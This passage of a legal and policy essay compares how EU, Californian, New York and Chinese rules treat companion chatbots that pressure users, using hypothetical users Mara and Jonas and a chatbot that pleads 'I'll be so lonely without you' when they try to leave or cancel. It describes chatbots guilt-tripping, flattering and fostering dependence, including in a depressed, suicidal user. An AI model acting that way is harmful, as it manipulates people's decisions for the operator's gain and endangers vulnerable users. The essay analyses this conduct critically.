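In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the practices that the AI Act prohibits. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the prohibitions mean. There seems to be no published decision applying the ban on manipulation to a chatbot, so anyone judging whether a particular message breaks it is predicting how it will be interpreted.

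Two cases show how much depends on the user. In one, Mara tells her chatbot that she may cancel, and it answers, "I'll be so lonely without you." In the other, the same chatbot sends that sentence to Jonas every night when he wants to go to bed or phone his brother. Jonas lives alone, has had severe depression for years and has told the chatbot that he thinks about suicide.

### Technique and purpose

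Both users can read the sentence, so it isn't subliminal, but it may be deceptive. The guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information in a way that undermines people's free choice, and the company has no evidence that its chatbot gets lonely. The company could answer that Mara knows she is talking to a program.

"Purposefully manipulative" is a better description of a chatbot that pleads with departing users. Under the guidelines, a technique qualifies if it is designed or objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A system prompt that tells the chatbot to plead with departing users would almost certainly qualify. A system can also pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it, according to the guidelines. So if a chatbot learned to plead because users rewarded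 pleading, the company can't defend itself by saying that nobody wrote the line. The case against the company would be much weaker if the chatbot pleaded only once, by accident.

The Act can apply to open as well as hidden influence, because its preamble also covers people who are aware of a technique but cannot control or resist it. If Janice's father were an AI system, the openness of his guilt trip would not exempt him.

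Since either an objective or an effect is enough, a regulator can look at how the messages affect people and doesn't need an internal memo proving what the company wanted. The wording is awkward for failed attempts, because a company that tries and fails to distort people's behaviour has the objective but hasn't caused anyone to take a different decision.

### Impaired decisions

Mara knows what the subscription costs, and the cancellation link works. The chatbot's message about being lonely may shift her attention from her budget to its supposed feelings, but she can still cancel in the morning. One sentence probably doesn't "appreciably" impair her ability to decide, a term used in both the AI Act and consumer law.

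Jonas reads the sentence when he is tired and ill, and he has read it every night for months. He may no longer question whether the chatbot needs him. The case for an appreciable impairment is much stronger here, but it would still need evidence, such as conversations in which he says he can't leave the chatbot alone.

A regulator also has to show that the message changed a decision. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues don't settle this, because they did not test whether a plea kept people subscribed. The company could find out with a randomised test, and a regulator could ask for the results. The AI Act covers any decision, including ones that don't involve money, such as Jonas staying up until three or not phoning his brother.

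### Significant harm

Mara's case probably fails on the harm requirement, even if a regulator proves everything else. She would lose 15 euros this month, or 180 euros over a year. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe, lasting and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Her loss is small and she can end it whenever she likes, so there is little reason under the guidelines to call it significant.

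A regulator might add the losses together. If a million users each pay 15 euros for one unwanted month, the company takes 15 million euros. The article mentions harm to a "group of persons", and the preamble allows for harms that accumulate over time. But the preamble also describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on people's health or financial interests, and a 15 euro loss hardly seems to qualify, however many people bear it. No court has decided whether many small losses can add up to significant harm.

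The possible harms to Jonas are serious enough. The guidelines give the example of a companion app whose human-like emotional cues make users attached and encourage addictive behaviour, with possible consequences that include suicide. Causation is harder to show, because feeling needed might even help to keep Jonas alive on a bad night. The regulator's case would be strong if the records showed that he slept less and less, that he stopped seeing his brother, or that the chatbot pleaded with him when he wanted to call a crisis line. On such facts the company has probably broken the law, and the regulator wouldn't have to wait for Jonas to come to harm, because a reasonable likelihood of harm is enough.

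### What counts as lawful persuasion

The guidelines separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as the system is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information and leaves people able to judge it freely. A chatbot that says "I'd advise you to stay. You have done the sleep exercises on most nights since March" comes close to this standard, and would meet it more fully if it added that the company earns money when the user stays. The preamble also protects common advertising practices that comply with other laws.

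The guidelines also discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. They conclude that the ban doesn't cover it because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. Many philosophers would say that the chatbot still wrongs smokers by influencing them without their awareness, but Article 5(1)(a) protects people's autonomy only when losing it is likely to cause significant harm.

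### Exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The exploitation must materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired the person's ability to make informed decisions, so a system can break this rule without deceiving anyone.

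The list of vulnerabilities is narrower than its wording suggests. The preamble's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. The guidelines add some temporary circumstances, such as being heavily in debt, but exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. Under the guidelines, exploiting loneliness may still break the ban on manipulation.

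Loneliness isn't on the list, which is strange for companion chatbots, whose most obvious customers are lonely people. Mara's guilt about leaving people isn't on the list either. Jonas's isolation doesn't count, but his long-term depression could count as a disability if it hinders his participation in ordinary life. A 13-year-old user would qualify by age. In each case the regulator would still have to prove that significant harm was likely, so this route doesn't help with small losses.

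### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* describes it as already binding. An EU amendment passed in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but not this one. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

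The duty does little to help Mara, who has always known she is talking to a program. Article 50 doesn't require the company to reveal that it told the chatbot to plead with departing customers, or that the plea was based on notes about her guilt.

The same article requires businesses that use an emotion recognition system to tell people about it. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A voice companion that detects sadness in Mara's tone could fall under this rule, but a text chatbot that infers sadness from her messages does not, even though it may have more information about her.

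### Why Italy fined Replika's maker

The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot came under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, rather than the AI Act. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company 5 million euros.

The authority gave three main reasons. When the authority intervened in 2023, Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no way to check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority found the age checks Luka introduced later still deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

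The authority had worried from the start about the risks to children and emotionally fragile people, but it did not fine Luka for making a chatbot affectionate or for pressuring anyone to stay. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, therefore reads too much into the fine by counting it among events that establish legal liability for "emotionally designed AI products".

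The case shows that privacy law can be easier to enforce than a rule on manipulation. A regulator can quickly read a privacy policy and test an age check, without having to prove how any message affected a user's decisions. The GDPR could also help Mara, because notes about her moods and sleep may count as health data. A company normally needs explicit consent to use such data, and if Mara agreed to let it remember her sleep problems so that it could suggest exercises, that consent wouldn't obviously cover using them to stop her cancelling.

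### What consumer law adds

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), which each EU country has written into national law, fits Mara's problem better. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices, along with any other practice that breaches professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. "Materially distort" means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The AI Act borrowed much of this wording but added a requirement of significant harm. The directive has no such requirement, so it applies even when only 15 euros is at stake.

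Keeping or ending a subscription is a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that an interpretation has emerged over the years under which continuing to use a service is one too. The teaser "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" can therefore fall under consumer law even if the user pays nothing extra.

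A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change her decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on her. Two existing rules on appeals to pity come close to the lonely message:

- The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy.
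- In *Orange Polska* (2019), a case about couriers who brought telephone contracts for customers to sign on the spot, the Court of Justice held that this sales method was not aggressive in itself. It could become so if, for example, the courier mentioned that his employer might give him a bad evaluation if the customer did not sign.

In both situations, the seller asks the customer to decide for the seller's sake. A chatbot has no job to lose, so the blacklist doesn't cover its plea. But it would be odd if a courier could not truthfully mention his evaluation while a company could freely invent a chatbot's loneliness. Mara's lawyer would still have to show that the company held power over her and that the message significantly impaired her freedom. Whether it did is uncertain, for the same reasons as under the AI Act.

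Much depends on which consumer a court has in mind. This is normally the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. A company would argue that such a person knows that programs don't get lonely. That defence is less secure after *Compass Banca* (2024), in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew that his chatbot ELIZA was only a program, but she still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

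If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group of vulnerable people, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group. The directive lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. People with severe depression, such as Jonas, could form such a group, but users who are merely stressed or sleeping badly probably could not.

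Courts must also consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Traders can usually deny that they knew about the misfortune, but this is difficult for a chatbot company that has saved "thinks about suicide" in its notes on Jonas.

### The gaps in the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, practices known as dark patterns. An online platform is a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public. Mara's private conversation with a wellbeing chatbot doesn't fit that definition. A service such as Character.AI, where users publish characters for others to talk to, may be a platform at least in part.

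Even on a platform, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act does not apply to practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. Most attempts to manipulate a customer fall under one or the other, so Article 25 adds little, despite its broad wording.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission's first new proposal on chatbots, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, would protect only minors. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains Article 14, which would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Companies would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch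 such chatbots on automatically or display them prominently.

Companies would thus have to prevent dependency, and no one would have to prove significant harm to a particular child. Roeingh's example is a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her that it missed her and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over months they may draw her away from other people.

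It is hard to say when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh suggests some warning signs, such as a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves or presents itself as irreplaceable. A sentence like "I'll be so lonely without you" would be easy to judge by these signs. A chatbot that is always patient and agreeable would be much harder to judge, and Roeingh points out that this behaviour can come from training, which Article 14 doesn't expressly address.

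The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This would remove one of the things that make a companion chatbot feel like a friend. It could also put children at risk, because a chatbot that has no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from the day before may fail to recognize the danger. The safety exception is meant for this situation, but it requires companies to keep the information and resist using it for anything else.

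According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The proposed EU Kids Act is somewhat narrower, since it targets dependency rather than companionship as such. It sets a minimum age for social media but not for chatbots. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions whether the rules match how children use AI. In a French survey she describes, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while their parents' answers suggested 26%. Among users that age, 14% said they confided in it.

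### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Adults would have to rely on the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, carry over its substance and add new rules for digital services. As a regulation, it would apply directly and replace the 27 national versions of the directive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions and can change any of it.

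Article 10 would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but closes its gap by covering every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover Mara's wellbeing app.

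A company would have a weak defence if it argued that a sentence from a language model isn't part of an interface's design, because the company also "operates" the chatbot and the conversation is most of what the customer sees. It would be harder to settle whether the lonely message manipulates her. A court would have to choose, as philosophers do, between accounts of manipulation that stress hidden influence and accounts that also cover open pressure. It would not need to find significant harm.

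A new blacklist would ban certain deceptive designs whatever their effect. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten in a draft that leaked shortly before publication. Several could apply to a chatbot:

- making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up;
- wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative;
- presenting a refusal as a bad choice;
- constantly pressing people to change a choice they have already made;
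- showing notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user.

The published list has ten entries. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions several of them, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If a user clicks "Cancel" and the chatbot repeatedly asks them to reconsider, the company may well break the rule against repeated attempts. Asking once, before the user has decided, probably doesn't break it.

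It is less clear whether the draft covers the preselected "Pause my subscription". The draft bans preset options that add products or extra quantities, and a pause adds nothing at first. The subscription rules may help Mara more. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), companies would have to provide a termination button for every online subscription, send reminders before renewal, and let customers cancel in only a few clicks. It is much easier to check whether a company meets these duties than whether a sentence manipulates someone.

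### A wider test of vulnerability

Article 5(3) of the proposal would replace the old reference to mental or physical infirmity. It lists disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement could count, even for someone who is neither ill nor gullible.

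The requirement that a misfortune be grave excludes a lot, though. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, argues that exhaustion, financial pressure or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect such moments. Jonas would easily meet the requirement. Mara is a little short of money and misses her sister, which might be exactly why the plea works on her, but hardly anyone would call that a grave misfortune.

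The proposal also leaves out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. Article 12 bans advertising based on profiling only when it targets minors or uses especially sensitive data, which includes health data. The article could therefore still protect Mara if her chatbot used notes about her sleep or moods to promote a renewal, but a court would first have to accept that the chatbot's message was an advertisement.

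### Addictive design and simulated relationships

In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would require services to let adults switch off features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it.

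Punto Informatico reported that the leaked draft had specific provisions on chatbots, especially those that simulate personal relationships. The published proposal may not have kept this wording. Domínguez de Olazábal says that Article 17 names autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. The last of these could include simulated relationships, but the article may not mention them. The KIDS Act's explicit rule on relationships applies only to chatbots that minors can access.

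An off switch would help a user who finds farewell messages irritating, but it would do much less for Jonas, who might feel that switching off the chatbot's affection was cruel. The Commission considered making companies turn off such features by default. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this partly because it worried about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, in which confusing settings would frustrate people, companies would blame EU rules, and someone would eventually propose weakening those rules.

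She also warns that a company could point to its off switch as proof that it treated users fairly, even though some addictive features may already be manipulative under Article 10. Parliament and the Council could prevent this by stating that offering a switch is no defence to manipulation.

### Supporters and critics

Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, promised "more choice and control for consumers" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). BEUC, the European consumer organisation, supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* and expects it to bring clearer guardrails. Before the proposal appeared, researchers had called for a blacklist of unacceptable manipulative, deceptive and addictive designs in a DSA Observatory policy brief (2026). Domínguez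 de Olazábal explains that a blacklist is useful because, although existing law often forbids such designs, regulators have had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments, and the designs have spread.

The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year. This figure includes the value of people's lost time, so it depends heavily on the value assigned to an hour of unwanted scrolling or chatting.

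ITIF (2026), an industry-friendly American technology think tank, attacks the idea of addictive design itself. It objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. If "excessive" use is the test, it argues, books and television might be addictive too. This last objection is a good one, since heavy use alone doesn't show a loss of autonomy. But a law against pressuring customers doesn't require a medical diagnosis. The teaser that delayed people in the farewell experiments is concerning whether or not it addicted anyone.

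Other critics want a stronger or tidier law. Sibony and colleagues think the regulation's title is misleading, because the rules would also cover offline selling. They support letting the Commission add new practices to the blacklist without a full legislative procedure, but want that power to cover the whole list, not only its digital part. Such a power would help regulate chatbots, which can adopt new manipulative techniques long before legislators have finished banning earlier ones. However, the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and companies may argue that a new outright ban is an essential element.

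*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, said before the proposal was published that the Commission would need to balance consumer protection against competitiveness and the single market. Companies care because, under the proposed timetable, they would have only 12 months from the law's entry into force to redesign their interfaces.

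### How much harm each law requires

The AI Act, existing consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act use similar language about distorted decisions but set very different thresholds for harm.

| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Digital Fairness Act (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None beyond a likely distorted transactional decision | None beyond likely deception, manipulation or distortion; none at all for blacklisted designs |
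| Decisions covered | Any | Commercial, including continued use of a service | Commercial, including continued use of a service |
| One lonely message to Mara | Probably lawful | Uncertain | Uncertain, but easier to challenge |
| The same message to Jonas every night | Probably unlawful if the evidence links it to serious harm | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Highest possible fine | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover | In coordinated cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles |

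Each country must set its maximum fine at 4% or more. The Digital Fairness Act would keep that minimum for national fines. The 6% limit would apply when the Commission itself acts against infringements that affect much of the Union, which it has no power to do under the present directive.

For most users, the low threshold in consumer law matters more than the large fines in the AI Act. A company that sends the same plea to a million customers may never significantly harm any of them, or may harm a few it can't identify in advance. Under consumer law, an authority could act against the message by showing that it was likely to change an average customer's decision unfairly, and the company's own retention tests might provide the evidence.

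## Consent, disclosure and the freedom to choose a chatbot companion

Some people do not want the protection these laws give them. They like their companion chatbots to be affectionate, they know a program writes the messages, and they resent officials telling them how much to value that affection.

### The case for leaving adults alone

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do something or give it up. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002) that living as one chooses can include doing things that look harmful. Adults can marry people their friends dislike, enter convents or spend every Saturday following a losing football team without having to prove that it is good for them. Using a companion chatbot requires less of a person than many of these attachments, and it rarely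 hurts anyone else.

Many users also know they are talking to a chatbot and value it anyway. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a postgraduate student, Li, who talked for more than five hours a day to a chatbot she had based on a video game character. She said it had pulled her out of self-doubt. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Song Wenxin, a designer who knew nobody her own age when she moved to Chengdu for her first job. She wanted a more experienced person who would put up with her, and a chatbot filled that role.

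An official who has never met either woman cannot easily judge what she would have done without the chatbot. People with plenty of friends lose little if companions disappear, so a ban does the most harm to those with the fewest alternatives. The state may also have its own aims. Song suspects that the government restricted companions partly because it wants women to have more children, and according to the same report this suspicion is common in China.

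This is a strong argument against banning companions for adults, but a much weaker defense of a company that makes a companion plead. Mara's freedom to have an affectionate chatbot doesn't entitle the company to use that affection to keep her money. In Mill's own best-known example, an officer may pull back a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide. So a defender of the user's freedom has to ask whether she knows what she is choosing.

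### What a user has agreed to

When Mara signed up, she accepted the terms of service and knew the chatbot would be friendly. To consent to its message about being lonely without her, she would have needed to read something like this: "If you try to cancel, the chatbot may say it will be lonely. We have no evidence that it gets lonely. We use the line because fewer people leave when they see it." If she had ticked a box agreeing to that, she would have little to complain about, but a company seems very unlikely to publish such a notice.

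People sometimes ask for pressure. Someone might choose a jealous vampire as a companion and enjoy its sulking, and Mara might tell her chatbot to nag her about her sleep exercises even when she says she is too tired. In both cases the user has chosen the method and the aim. But Mara's consent to being nagged about sleep doesn't entitle the company to nag her about her subscription.

Consent also becomes outdated when the product changes. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from its companions, and some users felt that a partner had turned into a stranger overnight. For a few days in April 2025, people who had chosen ChatGPT as a sensible assistant found that an update had made it overly flattering. A company can't ask permission for every adjustment, many of which fix faults, but it could reasonably ask again when an update changes how the chatbot expresses attachment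 or uses what a user has confided. To do so, the company must be able to describe the change beforehand, and OpenAI did not know how sycophantic ChatGPT had become when it released the April update.

A user should be able to withdraw her consent without being punished for it. If cancelling deletes ten months of her saved notes, she loses something she made herself. The company can prevent most of that loss by letting her download the notes. Leaving will still hurt, as ending any long attachment does, but the hurt alone doesn't show that anyone has trapped her.

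Consent is weakest for children and for people in a crisis. A 12-year-old can't foresee what two years of nightly conversations might do to her friendships, and a parent's permission mostly shows that the parent approves. Jonas, the severely depressed man who gets the lonely message every night, is an adult and may decide well on most days. But his consent on a good afternoon doesn't settle what the chatbot may say to him at two in the morning when he is thinking about suicide. While he is well, he could decide that it should put him through to his brother on such nights and never ask him to stay. Loneliness alone is no reason to discount an adult's consent, and a law that treated every lonely adult as incompetent would confirm the worst fears of people who oppose restrictions.

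### Does disclosure work?

If the trouble is that users don't know enough, the obvious remedy is to tell them more. There are at least three different things to tell Mara:

- "I am an AI program."
- "I am trying to persuade you to keep your subscription."
- "The company that runs me earns 15 euros a month if you stay."

Disclosure laws, including Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, mostly require telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and the evidence suggests that this does little to reduce the AI's persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The great majority believed the label they saw, but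 the labels did not significantly affect how much participants changed their minds.

However, a label can change how comforting a reply feels. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that AI-written replies to people's troubles made them feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard when told the reply came from an AI. Together, the two experiments suggest that a label may take away some of the comfort without reducing the persuasion. Both used brief exchanges with people who had not chosen an AI companion, so the effect on someone like Li could be smaller.

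Companion users object that they already know they are talking to a chatbot. A reminder can't correct a mistake they aren't making, although it might interrupt a long session. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that reminders could harm some isolated users by telling them, at a bad moment, that their only confidant is not a person. This warning is not yet evidence of how often the harm occurs, but it is a reason to test reminders on such users before requiring them everywhere.

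Mara lacks the other two disclosures, the aim and the money. The nearest experiment is discouraging, since the chatbot's promotion in the shopping study worked well despite "Sponsored" labels and a warning. Research on nudges also found that announcing a default option usually doesn't weaken its effect. But a label on a product differs from a chatbot stating the purpose of its plea while making it. De Freitas thinks people are less swayed when they see a manipulative intention, and a company could test this cheaply by adding the second disclosure to half of its cancellation messages.

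Disclosure could be worth having even if it changed nobody's decision. Mara is entitled to know who profits from her staying, just as a patient is entitled to know that her surgeon owns the clinic. But a company shouldn't be able to use the notice to claim that whatever it did next was fair.

### California requires notices and crisis plans

California, New York and China protect users of companion chatbots in three different ways. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, relies mostly on informing users. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs with human-like responses and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including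 a referral to a hotline or text line.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 does not stop a chatbot from telling an adult that it will be lonely without her. Legislators knew about such messages, because an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature described companions that write "I miss you" to inactive users to make them feel guilty. As introduced, the bill would have required companies to avoid addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards, according to StateScoop. The enacted text mentions neither. It respects adults' choices only minimally, since it makes sure they know they are talking to a machine but leaves companies free to use these tactics on them.

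In September 2026 California added a stricter law for children, SB 1119. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that it limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and makes operators alert parents to threats of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June draft that set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change.

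That draft also required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defined these as replies that validate the user, with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, so much that they are likely to substantially impair her "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The wording comes from California's existing definition of a dark pattern. It is a sensible model for a rule on chatbots because it allows praise for a good essay but covers flattery that impairs someone's judgement. But it would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know how the praise affected the child.

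### New York restricts what companions may say to minors

A 2025 New York law already requires recurring reminders that a companion isn't human, along with referrals in a crisis. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, regulates the conversation itself. From 1 January 2027, it bans operators from providing twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. Some are uncontroversial, such as encouraging self-harm, urging a child to keep the conversations secret or producing sexually explicit material. Others are common in ordinary conversation. The chatbot may not suggest that it feels human emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user.

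If Mara were 16 and lived in Albany, the law would forbid one of her five replies, "I'll be so lonely without you", and probably another, "Don't cancel. I know what you need", because it claims the role of an authority. Strangely, it would also forbid the honest recommendation. "You told me that you sleep better" uses information about her health from an earlier session, and the law bans using such information if the user gave it in a previous session or more than twelve hours ago. "I'd advise you to stay" may also count as a personal opinion. Only the bare price and the cancellation link are clearly allowed. The preselected pause is a matter for other laws.

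The ban on memory, unlike the one the European Commission has proposed, has no exception for safety. If a girl told a chatbot that she wanted to die, it could not use that information the next day.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would cover homework tutors and shopping assistants. The final text exempts customer service and technical tools, but only if they can't talk about anything else. A tutoring chatbot that chats about a pupil's weekend would still be covered, and it would be unclear whether telling her she had done well counted as flattery.

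The law also affects adults. An operator may give someone the restricted features only after checking that she is not a minor, and it can't just take her word for it. An adult who refuses the check gets the children's version. The law does require at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps her anonymous to the operator, and companies must generally delete the information after the check. These protections matter a great deal because people may discuss subjects as private as their marriages with a companion.

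New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A contract can't waive a company's liability, so no one's consent counts when the user is a minor, not even a parent's.

### China regulates dependence at every age

China's Interim Measures, which came into force on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, providers may not pander to users, including adults, in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships, or use psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests.

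Article 19 directly addresses the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. When a user asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the interaction to keep her there. This rule covers both "I want to say one more thing" and the plea of loneliness, and an inspector can check compliance without deciding what counts as manipulation. But leaving a conversation is different from cancelling a subscription, so the article might not cover Mara's lonely message, which would then fall under the vaguer rule on unreasonable decisions.

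Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companions. The service must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. It must also prominently tell users who seem dependent that an AI is producing the messages.

| | California: SB 243 | New York: S9051B | China: Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Notices and crisis protocols | Banned features | Banned aims and tactics, plus supervision |
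| Whom it protects | Everyone, minors more | Minors; adults must pass an age check | Everyone, minors more |
| "I'll be so lonely without you", said to an adult who is leaving the chat | Lawful | Lawful after an age check | Unlawful if it obstructs her exit |
| Maximum sum per case | Greater of actual losses or 1,000 dollars per violation, paid to the user | 25,000 dollars per violation in civil penalties | 200,000 yuan (about 25,000 euros) in fines, and suspension of the service |

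The Chinese rules come closest to addressing the behaviour that worries philosophers, but they also give the state the most control. Providers must ask users for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, and must alert that contact if someone's life is in danger. This could save Jonas, but it could also keep him from confiding in anyone. The article that forbids manipulation also forbids content that offends "socialist core values", which limits what a companion can say to a user about politics.

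Xin (辛, 2026) compares American and Chinese law in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai based on China's draft rules. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets the user decide what form an artificial relationship takes and intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide. Chinese law, Xin argues, starts from the user's vulnerability and place among other people. The description of American law fits SB 243 well but no longer fits New York, where the legislature has rejected individual choice for minors almost completely.

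### When companions disappeared in China

On the day the rules took effect, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao scrapped their companion features. Qwen shut them down at once. Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them. But the two apps' servers aren't connected, and users doubted the characters would be the same after the move. Doubao had reported more than 8 million custom agents in May 2024.

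A woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend told the Associated Press that she never got to say goodbye. Other users deleted the apps in protest or pasted their old conversations into rival products to recreate their partners. A user named Chen told Sixth Tone about a companion she had based on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She and the companion had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. After the shutdown, she joined a campaign group and paid another platform for a replacement, but it never felt the same.

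The grief is real, and the rules contributed to it. They do not ban romantic companions for adults, but the companies chose to withdraw them, perhaps because nobody could say how much affection would count as inducing dependence. The fines are trivial for firms of this size, but an order to suspend a service would be serious. A vague rule can therefore lead companies to withdraw far more than it prohibits, and this could happen in New York too.

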